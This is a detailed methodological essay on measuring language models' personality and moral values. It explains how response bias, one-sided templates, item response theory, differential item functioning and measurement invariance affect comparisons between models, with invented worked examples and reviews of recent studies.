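In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff tested 56 models without giving them characters to play, treating each model as one respondent. Forty-six had downloadable weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The models completed 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk preference, including questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between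 lotteries. The researchers compared the models' responses with existing data from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

Their method compares forward-keyed items with reverse-keyed ones. On the neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreement raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. In a lottery task, the equivalent is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others. A trait moves the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whereas a bias towards high numbers or towards one label moves them in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

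$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. Let $\bar{R}_f$ and $\bar{R}_r$ be a respondent's mean answers to forward and reverse items, before any rescoring. Half their difference estimates how far the trait is from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias:

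$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

Here are three invented models answering two items on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), with a midpoint of 3.

| Model | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

C and D seem equally anxious and E seems calm if we look only at the first item. The second item shows that D and E are both neutral on the trait and differ only in how readily they agree.

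If the second item had also been a forward item, C and D would have answered 4 to both items and E would have answered 2 to both, which would have hidden this and given an alpha of 1. With the forward and reverse items in the table, alpha is −2 after the second item is rescored, even though the totals of 8, 6 and 6 correctly put C above D and E. In this example, alpha is higher for the test that confuses trait with bias than for the test that separates them.

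### What drives the differences between models

If models differ mainly in a trait, those with high means on forward items should have low means on reverse items. If they differ mainly in bias, the two means should rise and fall together. The correlation between the two means was between −0.69 and −0.82 among people, depending on the personality trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 among the models.

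Under the formula above, a correlation of $\rho$ means that bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the combined variance in trait and bias. For neuroticism, bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, the shares are 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

These shares compare how much models differ in bias with how much they differ in a trait. They do not mean that 81–90% of any one model's answer is bias. If training makes most models similarly agreeable, even a modest bias can account for most of the remaining differences between them. The comparison is still the right one for a ranking, which depends entirely on differences between models.

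Some models were biased towards high answers and others towards low ones, so acquiescence alone, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, does not explain the problem. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes an earlier study in which changes to the questions affected models' answers, but not in a consistent direction.

Among the models with downloadable weights, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant. The commercial models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

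Across the 29 instruments, the models' answers looked much less consistent when a larger share of the items were reverse-keyed. The correlation between that share and the mean correlation between items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to about zero and alpha became negative, reaching −0.52 on one task.

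Meyer and colleagues checked several other explanations. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 under ten ways of presenting the items and reading the answers. Reversing the answer scale for every item at once did not help, because the test was still one-sided. Difficulty with the word "not" was not the cause either, since leaving out personality items that contained a negation barely changed the correlations between forward and reverse means.

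### One-sided moral templates

The same problem can arise when researchers average over prompt templates. Ten paraphrases of "Should she keep the promise?" form a one-sided test, because "yes" always means keeping it. Ten templates that always list the promise-keeping action as option A are also one-sided, as is the questionnaire in the Greatest Good Benchmark.

Suppose a researcher gives many models the same dilemma in ten templates. In each template, 10% of the variance between models comes from their stance on the dilemma, 50% from their bias towards "yes" and 40% from independent noise. The researcher can have "yes" favour the same action in all ten templates, or use five flip pairs, in which "yes" favours one action in the first template and the opposite action in the second.

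| Templates | Alpha | Variance in the average due to stance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with the same meaning of "yes" | 0.94 | 16% |
| Five flip pairs, each template counted as an item | 0.32 | 71% |
| Five flip pairs, each pair averaged first | 0.71 | 71% |

The alpha of 0.94 is accurate, since ten more paraphrases of the same kind would rank the models in nearly the same order. But 78% of the variance in the models' average scores comes from bias. Alpha counts the models' biases as stable differences between them, and so would a generalizability coefficient calculated from these templates.

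Balancing the templates makes the average much more informative but lowers alpha to 0.32. The biases cancel in the average, but they still make the two halves of each pair disagree, which alpha's formula counts as unreliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) defend alpha as a lower bound on reliability, so the true figure can be higher. In this example, averaging each pair before calculating alpha gives the correct reliability, 0.71.

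This also limits what we can conclude from the low alphas in Meyer's study. Meyer and colleagues write that reliability vanishes on balanced instruments, but alpha can also be near zero or negative when a small trait exists alongside a large bias. The bias estimates support this reading, because they leave 10–19% of the variation in personality to the traits. A long, balanced questionnaire might measure that part reasonably well.

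### Are any differences between models real?

Some differences between models persist when the wording changes and reflect more than a tendency to agree. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, wrote a questionnaire specifically for language models. One scale measures how readily a model claims distress, loss of control and flaws, and the other measures how readily it claims warmth, absorption and meaning. They gave 41 models three versions of the questionnaire that had no sentences in common.

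Scores on the same scale correlated at 0.84 between versions, while scores on different scales correlated at only 0.27. If the models differed only in how readily they agreed, the two correlations should have been about the same. The scales' alphas of 0.82–0.94 are weaker evidence, because only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, so a habit of agreeing still has two-thirds of its full effect on the score.

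Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The raw scores correlated at about 0.6 with a measure of the tendency to agree, based on pairs of items with opposite meanings. In a second sample, the two scales correlated at 0.36, but at only 0.03 after a statistical correction for this tendency. The distinction between the scales therefore seems real, but a model's raw score on either one partly reflects how readily it agrees. The questionnaire also asks models to describe themselves, which is a different task from judging a dilemma.

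Meyer and colleagues did not test moral judgement. Some of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model, so a model may have no trait for them to measure. A model can at least discuss a moral dilemma. The exact figure of 81–90% should not be applied to moral surveys.

Most of the 56 models were fairly small, and Meyer and colleagues consider ten commercial models too few for firm conclusions. They also ran their main tests at temperature 0, where a slight preference and a strong one produce the same answer, so the size of the bias could change if answers were sampled. They think a large change is unlikely, but they did not test this.

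Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, come somewhat closer to morality. They had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including one for morality, at temperature 1. Some models gave higher morality ratings overall than others, which they describe as substantial bias. But the models were asked whether they related a word to morality or rules, not whether something was right or wrong. Because the question had no reverse-keyed version, the difference could also mean that some models do associate more words with morality.

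### Ranking dilemmas and ranking models

Finding that bias dominates the differences between models does not mean that a model's answers are arbitrary. The two kinds of variance are separate, as the formula that Kriegmair and Wulff use for their word ratings makes clear. Applied to dilemmas, it describes model $j$'s rating of dilemma $i$ in run $k$ as

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

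Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\tau_i$ is the part of a dilemma's rating that all models share, and $\beta_j$ is how much higher or lower model $j$ rates everything. The term $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's individual response to that dilemma, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise. In the word ratings, the shared part accounted for 32% of the variance on average and the individual part for 17%.

A model's bias $\beta_j$ cancels out when a researcher compares that model's scores on two dilemmas, but not when the researcher compares its scores with another model's. Suppose two models have the same stance on three dilemmas, and an unbiased scale would score the dilemmas 2, 3 and 4. The first model has no bias and gives those ratings, while the second has a bias of +1 and gives 3, 4 and 5. Both order the dilemmas correctly and would do so again with another set of one-sided templates. But the first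 model's average is 3 and the second's is 4, and this false difference would recur just as reliably.

Huang found that, for a given model, balanced questions and free text rank dilemmas in much the same order. Meyer's results are compatible with this finding because they compare models, not dilemmas within a model. Serapio-García and colleagues report alphas from a third comparison, between characters played by the same model.

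A constant bias can still change the order of dilemmas if "yes" favours following a rule in some dilemmas and breaking it in others. A model with a bias of +1 and a neutral stance on two dilemmas would answer 4 to both, but reverse scoring one of them would turn its 4 into a 2. Questionnaires mix forward and reverse items so that the bias cancels in each respondent's total, but it remains in the individual items. Asking about every dilemma in both directions removes the bias from both the model's overall score and the order of the dilemmas.

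## What does item response theory add to a plain average?

Item response theory replaces a plain average with a formula for the probability of each answer. Its main benefit is making the assumptions behind the average explicit, so researchers can test them. The formula also lets them correct scores for missing templates, give some questions more weight than others and calculate realistic margins of error. But when every language model answers every question, the simplest formula ranks the models exactly as their averages do, and no version of it can distinguish a moral trait from a bias that all the questions share.

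### Trait, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest formula is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. For language model $m$ and dilemma $d$, the probability of the answer coded 1 is

$$P(y_{md} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in Huang's formula. In an exam, 1 means a correct answer, $\theta$ is the student's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. A moral choice has no correct option, so the researcher decides which action counts as 1.

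Suppose the researcher codes the action that a cost–benefit calculation favours as 1. Then $\theta$ is the model's leaning towards such actions, and the difficulty $b$ is the value of $\theta$ at which a model has an even chance of choosing this action. Missing a lunch appointment to drive an injured stranger to hospital would have a low difficulty, perhaps −1, and torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing might have a difficulty of 3. A model with $\theta = 1$ would choose the cost–benefit action 88% of the time in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. A high difficulty means only that few models choose the action. If the researcher coded the other action as 1, every $\theta$ and $b$ would change sign.

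The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, $a_d$, for each dilemma:

$$P(y_{md} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_d(\theta_m - b_d)\big)$$

Discrimination ($a$) is how sharply the answer depends on the trait ($\theta$). For a dilemma with $b = 0$, moving $\theta$ from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88 if $a = 2$, but only from 0.38 to 0.62 if $a = 0.5$.

A plain average gives every dilemma the same weight, as if all discriminations were equal. Suppose three dilemmas have discriminations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. One language model chooses the cost–benefit action only in the first dilemma, for an average of 0.33, and another chooses it only in the other two, for an average of 0.67. The two-parameter estimate reverses this ranking because it increases with the sum of the discriminations for the dilemmas where a model chose that action, which is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second.

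This weighting helps only if $\theta$ is the intended trait. $\theta$ captures whatever makes the answers vary together, and with one-sided templates that may be a bias towards "yes". The questions most affected by the bias would then get the most weight, and the score could be further from the models' moral stances than the plain average is.

Researchers in the Rasch tradition object to such weights for a different reason. Sachdeva and Boudol explain in *Rating the Raters* (2026) that these researchers keep the formula fixed and treat a poor fit as evidence of a problem with the questions or the raters. That approach finds questions that behave unlike the rest, but it would not find a bias that affects them all equally.

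### A term for the template

The many-facet Rasch model adds a term $c_t$ for the severity of template $t$, meaning how much the template lowers the log-odds of the answer coded 1:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mdt}}{1 - p_{mdt}} = \theta_m - b_d - c_t$$

The next table gives invented results for three language models on one dilemma, in the three answer formats from Scherrer and colleagues' survey. A dash means the model refused every time.

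| Model | Letter | Copy | Yes or no | Plain average | Estimated $\theta$ | Average with gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.20 | – | 0.35 | −1.39 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

F's answers match H's wherever both answered, but the plain averages make F look like G. F's average is low because F refused under the most favourable template, while G refused under the least favourable one. If we set the dilemma's difficulty to 0, the severities are −1.39, 0 and 1.39, and the formula gives F and H the same trait. Entering 0.5 for the empty cells, as Scherrer and colleagues did, would still not separate F from G, because both would average 0.40.

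The correction requires that each template shift every model's log-odds by the same amount. It also requires that refusals be unrelated to the answers the models would have given, which may not be true of moral refusals. If H were the only model with missing answers and refused only when it was inclined to choose the action, the filled-in value would be wrong.

The many-facet formula also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and all items discriminate equally. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls both assumptions potentially unrealistic and describes generalized versions that relax them. Language models may well not be equally consistent, since the width in Huang's fit varied greatly between models.

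Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech, then fitted an item response model to the ratings. In their formula, $\theta$ describes the comment, and each language model has its own severity. Each step of the rating scale has a threshold for how much more is needed to move from one rating to the next. The scale calibrated on the models' ratings ordered the comments much as the scale calibrated on human ratings did (a correlation of 0.92).

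The thresholds should rise with each step, but they were out of order on the items about dehumanization, violence and genocide. A plain average would not show this because it treats all steps as equal. Measuring agreement between the models would not have revealed it either, because they agreed well on the violence item (0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a similar formula makes it cheaper to test many templates. The method, PromptEval, studies one language model at a time and gives each template $i$ a parameter $\theta_i$ and each benchmark question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$:

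$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

The researcher tests a small, balanced selection of template–question pairs, fits the formula to those results and predicts the rest. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated how accuracy varied across 100 templates, using about as many evaluations as running two templates in full.

PromptEval measures accuracy, but a version that measured moral values could report the range of scores across templates as well as their mean. However, it would score each template by its average over all dilemmas, so a template that shifted answers towards an action in half of them and away from it in the other half could appear to have no effect.

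### Equal totals from different answers

In the Rasch and many-facet formulas, no model finds particular items unusually easy or hard. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, allow for such interactions by placing models and items on a shared map:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1 - p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

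Here $\beta_i$ is the easiness of item $i$, and the last term is the distance between the language model's position $z_m$ and the item's position $w_i$. A shorter distance means a better chance of a correct answer. Luo and colleagues fitted this latent space model to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

In several tasks, questions whose correct answer was "Yes" were grouped separately on the map from those whose correct answer was "No". On one task, the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong. A model that always said "Yes" would get exactly these results, although the 49% accuracy on its own looks like guessing.

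Luo and colleagues then added a term for how well each model did on questions that shared the same correct answer. The totals of a Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 questions, but leaving the new term out of their scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

The new ranking isn't necessarily better. In a separate test of 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option labels with a ranking based on the full text of the options. The correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after they added the correction for labels.

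This study also concerns accuracy. A moral survey has no answer key, but the researcher knows which action each "yes" or letter stands for, and could add a similar term if the templates balance which answer goes with which action.

### Paraphrases are not separate items

All these formulas assume local independence, meaning that once the trait and the item parameters are known, one answer doesn't help predict another. Paraphrases of one dilemma violate this assumption when the goal is to measure a model's general leaning. A model may reject lying to a dying patient more often than its other answers would predict, and that tendency will affect its answers to every paraphrase of the dilemma. Twenty paraphrases are then closer to one piece of evidence about its general leaning than to twenty.

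A testlet model repairs this by adding an effect that all versions of a dilemma share:

$$\ln\frac{p_{mdt}}{1 - p_{mdt}} = \theta_m - b_d - c_t + \gamma_{md}$$

The group of paraphrases is the testlet, and $\gamma_{md}$ is how far model $m$'s response to dilemma $d$ departs from what its general leaning predicts. Suppose these departures have a standard deviation of 1, and the two possible answers to each prompt are about equally likely. The table gives approximate standard errors for $\theta$.

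| Design | Treating answers as independent | With the shared effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dilemmas, 20 paraphrases each | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 5 dilemmas, 200 paraphrases each | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 100 dilemmas, 1 wording each | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With five dilemmas, using ten times as many paraphrases barely improves the estimate, but the analysis that ignores the shared effect makes the estimate look more than three times as precise.

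The shared effect is an error only when the goal is to measure a general leaning. When the goal is to rank dilemmas within one model, the ranking should capture any special reluctance to lie to dying patients, and several paraphrases help to measure it.

A common check for dependence is Yen's $Q_3$, the correlation between two items' residuals after the fit. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applied it to accuracy benchmarks and found little dependence. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, only 1% of item pairs exceeded the usual threshold of 0.20 after an adjustment, probably because the items in those pairs shared a template or topic. This result gives little reason to expect independence in template averaging, where every pair of paraphrases shares a dilemma. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) also warns of dependence when several judgements concern one piece of text.

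The problem affects how we should read *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026). It tested seven language models as judges of summaries, conversations and images, using each judging prompt in its original form and with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The fit uses a graded response model, which gives the probability that text or image $j$ receives a rating of at least $k$ under prompt variant $p$:

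$$P(Y_{pj} \geq k) = \sigma\big(\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)$$

Each prompt variant has its own discrimination $\alpha_p$ and thresholds $\beta_{pk}$, while $\theta_j$ is the quality of the thing being judged. Choi and colleagues report marginal reliability, which is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that does not come from estimation error, and consider 0.7 acceptable. They also report prompt inconsistency, which is how much the spread of estimated quality within each rating varies between variants, relative to the mean spread. It should be below 0.1.

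For images, reliability was high (0.80–0.96), but inconsistency ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. A judge can therefore order images precisely even when trivial edits to the prompt change how it uses the rating scale. High reliability also doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because if a judge misreads an image in the same way under all four variants, the misreading becomes part of $\theta_j$ and counts as quality. Choi and colleagues compare the judges with people in a separate step, which could reveal such errors. The study concerns judgements of quality, not moral values.

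### Is there one moral dimension?

A single average also assumes that the answers reflect one dimension. High correlations between items are weak evidence of this, because the average correlation can be high even when the items measure several dimensions (*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, 2025).

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices meet the minimal requirement of fitting some ranking of moral violations. If a model usually judges disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than physical harm, it should usually judge disloyalty worse than physical harm. They gave five models pairs of vignettes, each describing a violation of one of seven principles, and asked which violation was worse. They used six blocks of vignettes, each in two presentation orders, and read the answer probabilities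 directly from the models' first token.

The majority choices fitted a ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 sets met a stricter standard, in which the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Reversing the order of the vignettes changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets, and they call it an artefact of averaging.

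That conclusion goes somewhat too far. Seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so an average of noisy rankings could be a good summary and still match none of them exactly. If coin flips decided all 21 pairs, a consistent ranking would appear about once in 400 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain four out of five. The averages probably reflect a real shared tendency, especially at the two ends of the ranking, but they do not show that a model applies that ranking when it makes a particular choice.

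Comparisons of many models' questionnaire scores also raise doubts about a single moral dimension. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), 50 models answered 45 questionnaires written for people. The researchers calculated one score per questionnaire and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination, the first component, accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second component accounted for 12.0%.

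Models that scored high on the first component, which is not a moral trait, tended to endorse statements about inner experience and reject socially desirable ones. Human ratings of six item properties, including these two, explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component, so much of its meaning is still unclear. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 correlated with the component at more than 0.5 in absolute value. Two models could therefore differ on a values questionnaire partly because one is more likely to claim an inner life.

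Within the moral and political questionnaires, the number of dimensions varied:

| Questionnaire | Models with complete answers | Items | Dimensions kept | Variance linked to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations | 34 | 32 | 2 | 23.5% |
| Schwartz values | 35 | 30 | 3 | 20.2% |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 31 | 22 | 3 | 19.7% |
| Social dominance | 39 | 16 | 1 | 33.8% |

These counts are tentative, because a factor analysis with 34 respondents and 32 items can easily miss a real dimension or produce a spurious one. They still don't support treating the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as a single scale.

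*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect each of six moral foundations from the internal activity of models with downloadable weights. The directions the classifiers used had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, so the foundations overlapped but remained distinct. This result concerns how models represent moral content, which may differ from how they choose.

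### Cost–benefit against rules

Many moral surveys place models on one axis from cost–benefit reasoning to rule-following. Research on people suggests that this axis combines separate traits. *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (2019) treats the two halves of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, as separate dimensions that relate to different individual characteristics.

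A single average would hide that distinction. On the scores Marraffini and colleagues published, Gemma 1.1 7B would average 4.49 across all nine items and people would average 3.50. Gemma would seem more utilitarian than people, even though it is less willing to sacrifice anyone.

Even among dilemmas about causing harm, one score can hide two different patterns. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) measures people's moral inclinations with process dissociation, which uses two kinds of dilemma. In incongruent dilemmas, harming someone produces the best outcome, so rules and outcomes conflict. In congruent dilemmas, the harm isn't worth it, so both favour rejecting it. Let $U$ be the probability that outcomes decide the answer, and $D$ the probability that the rule against harm decides it when outcomes do not. The probabilities of rejecting harm are then

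$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) = U + (1-U)D, \qquad P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}) = (1-U)D$$

Suppose models J and K both reject harm in 60% of incongruent dilemmas. J also rejects it in 60% of congruent ones, so $U = 0$ and $D = 0.6$. K rejects it in all the congruent ones, so $U = 0.4$ and $D = 1$. A survey with only incongruent dilemmas gives both models the same score, even though K's answers depend on both outcomes and rules, while J's don't depend on outcomes and may only reflect a tendency to answer "no". *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, a study of models deliberating in groups, uses a questionnaire that also estimates a third quantity, the preference for inaction.

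A single axis is therefore defensible as a summary of choices in one kind of dilemma, such as those in which harming one person saves several, but not as a general measure of how utilitarian a model is. Even human answers may not reduce to a few traits. *Scruples* (2020) fitted latent traits to people's choices between pairs of actions, but the traits explained little of the variation. Pairing the actions at random may have made any structure harder to find.

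### Fits to value questions, and too few models

IRT can measure more than accuracy. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) fits a five-dimensional graded response model to personality answers. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, came closer to moral values with 105 statements about American politics. They fitted a two-parameter model to whether a language model declined to take a position, and a second model to how far its remaining answers leaned left or right. Standard GPT-3.5 declined 92.6% of the time, while versions trained to hold left-wing or right-wing views declined less than 2% of the time. Separating refusal from stance is an advantage over an average, which either mixes refusals with the other answers or discards them. But GPT-3.5's estimated stance is based on only about 7% of its answers.

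In these formulas, a stronger trait makes agreement with a given statement either always more likely or always less likely. That may be wrong for moderate statements, which people at both extremes reject. In ideal-point models, respondents instead prefer the answer closest to their own position. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, fitted a model of this kind to answers from 39 language models that are now old. Each language model answered five moral questions together, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. It did this 161 times, each time choosing from 100 sets of answers that forced different trade-offs.

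Seror first tested whether the choices were consistent enough to come from stable preferences. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of random simulations, and about two would be expected to be by chance. Those seven had estimated ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. These models may hold moderate views, but largely random choices would probably also give estimates near the middle. Seror acknowledges that inconsistent choices limit the validity of the fitted preferences.

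None of these studies fits a single IRT model to many language models' moral choices under several templates. Huang's analysis includes the necessary elements, but it treats each language model separately.

Using item response theory to compare language models would require many independent models. Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb of five respondents per item, and reached 630 respondents by running six models 105 times each. These runs are not independent, because runs of the same model share parameters and training. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* calls this pseudoreplication, and Lin notes that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. The six models also came from only two original models, with three versions of each.

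The same workflow suggests using at least 20 models for stable estimates of variance in multilevel analyses, and advises researchers with very few models to limit their conclusions to the ones they tested. Even Luo's 1,348 models include many variants of the same few originals. Public models may be too few and too closely related to support a detailed IRT analysis of how their values differ.

The shortage of respondents matters much less when a researcher ranks dilemmas within one model. The dilemmas then serve as respondents and the templates as items, and the researcher can write hundreds of unrelated dilemmas. Choi's study similarly treats texts as respondents and prompt variants as items.

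## Do templates affect all models in the same way?

Changing a template's wording can alter many of one model's answers and few of another's, and it can shift two models' answers in opposite directions. A ranking of models therefore depends partly on which templates the researcher chose. Psychologists call this problem differential item functioning (DIF) and have tests for it, but those tests can miss bias or mistake a real moral difference for bias.

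### How the mix of templates can reverse a ranking

Suppose models L and M have the same stance on a dilemma, and each would choose action 1 with probability 0.5 if the question's form had no effect. Template 1 raises L's log-odds by 1 and lowers M's by 1, which gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Template 2 does the reverse. The table shows each model's average probability for three sets of six templates.

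| Copies of template 1 | Copies of template 2 | L's average | M's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

L seems to favour action 1 more than M does in the first row and less in the last, although neither model has changed. If template 1 had raised both models' log-odds by 1 and template 2 had lowered both by 1, the two models' averages would have been equal under every mix of templates.

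L's own dilemmas would still be in the right order, as long as each template shifted L's log-odds equally on all of them.

### What counts as DIF

An item shows DIF when respondents with the same trait level but from different groups have different chances of giving a certain answer. Write $g$ for the group and $Y_i$ for the answer to item $i$. The item is free of DIF if

$$P(Y_i = 1 \mid \theta, g) = P(Y_i = 1 \mid \theta)$$

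for every trait level and every group. In a moral survey, an item is one dilemma in one template, so the same dilemma with lettered options and with a yes-or-no question counts as two items. The groups can be model families such as Claude and GPT, languages, or people and models.

A template shows differential item functioning (DIF) if the gap between two groups of models under that template is larger or smaller than we would predict from their other answers. A gap alone is not enough, because the groups might simply differ in their values. That could be the case if, for example, Claude models chose the cost–benefit action less often than GPT models under every template.

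DIF is uniform when the gap in log-odds between groups is the same at every trait level, and non-uniform when the gap changes with the trait. In item response theory, uniform DIF means that an item's difficulty differs between groups, and non-uniform DIF means that its discrimination differs. The next table gives the probability of answer 1 for an invented item.

| Trait level | Group 1 | Group 2, uniform DIF | Group 2, non-uniform DIF |
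|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

In the last column, group 2 is less likely than group 1 to give answer 1 at a low trait level and more likely at a high one. If the respondents' traits were spread evenly around zero, both groups would give answer 1 equally often overall, so comparing their averages would not reveal the difference.

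The usual logistic-regression test looks for both kinds at once:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG$$

Here $p$ is the probability of answer 1, $S$ is a matching score that stands in for the trait (often the respondent's total on the other items), and $G$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The researcher fits the formula with $S$ alone, then adds $G$, then adds the product $SG$. A clear improvement in fit from adding $G$ indicates uniform DIF, and one from adding $SG$ indicates non-uniform DIF. If $S$ measured the trait perfectly, the uniform column in the table would give $\beta_2 = -1$ and $\beta_3 = 0$, and the non-uniform column $\beta_2 = 0$ and $\beta_3 = 1$.

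### From one item to a whole test

Measurement invariance extends the same idea from single items to a whole test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993. A test is invariant if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. For ratings, researchers usually check this with a linear formula:

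$$X_i = \nu_i + \lambda_i\theta + \varepsilon_i$$

The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the answer to item $i$ depends on the trait, the intercept $\nu_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to those of the previous level.

| Level | What the groups must share | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
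| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Amount of noise | Scores that are equally precise in every group |

Unequal intercepts across models correspond to uniform differential item functioning (DIF), and unequal loadings to non-uniform DIF. Ranking models by their average scores therefore requires scalar invariance (equal loadings and intercepts across models), but ranking dilemmas within one model requires no invariance between models.

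Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't assume invariance between language models, since developers fine-tune them on different data. They point out that MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so being good at law raises a model's plain average more than being good at chemistry. They accept such a benchmark for ranking models on a given set of questions, but not for measuring general intelligence. Similarly, an average over six templates can rank models on those templates, but researchers shouldn't treat it as a measure of moral disposition unless they show that the templates work alike in all the models.

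### The same edit in different models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests on Reddit posts provide the most direct evidence on moral judgments. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers altered the layout of the task, and the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Runs not unanimous | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system prompt |
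|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10% | 30% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most repeatable answers of the four models, but moving the instructions changed more of its verdicts than of any other model's. Each layout figure comes from only 100 posts, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as that between 39% and 11%. Sensitivity to one edit also did not predict sensitivity to the other, since GPT-4.1 was the second most stable model when the explanation came first.

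Flip rates don't measure which way answers changed, so these figures alone can't show how far the edits moved the models' averages. But on yes-or-no questions, Huang found that both Google configurations leaned towards the option printed first, while every Claude configuration with a sizeable position bias leaned towards the last.

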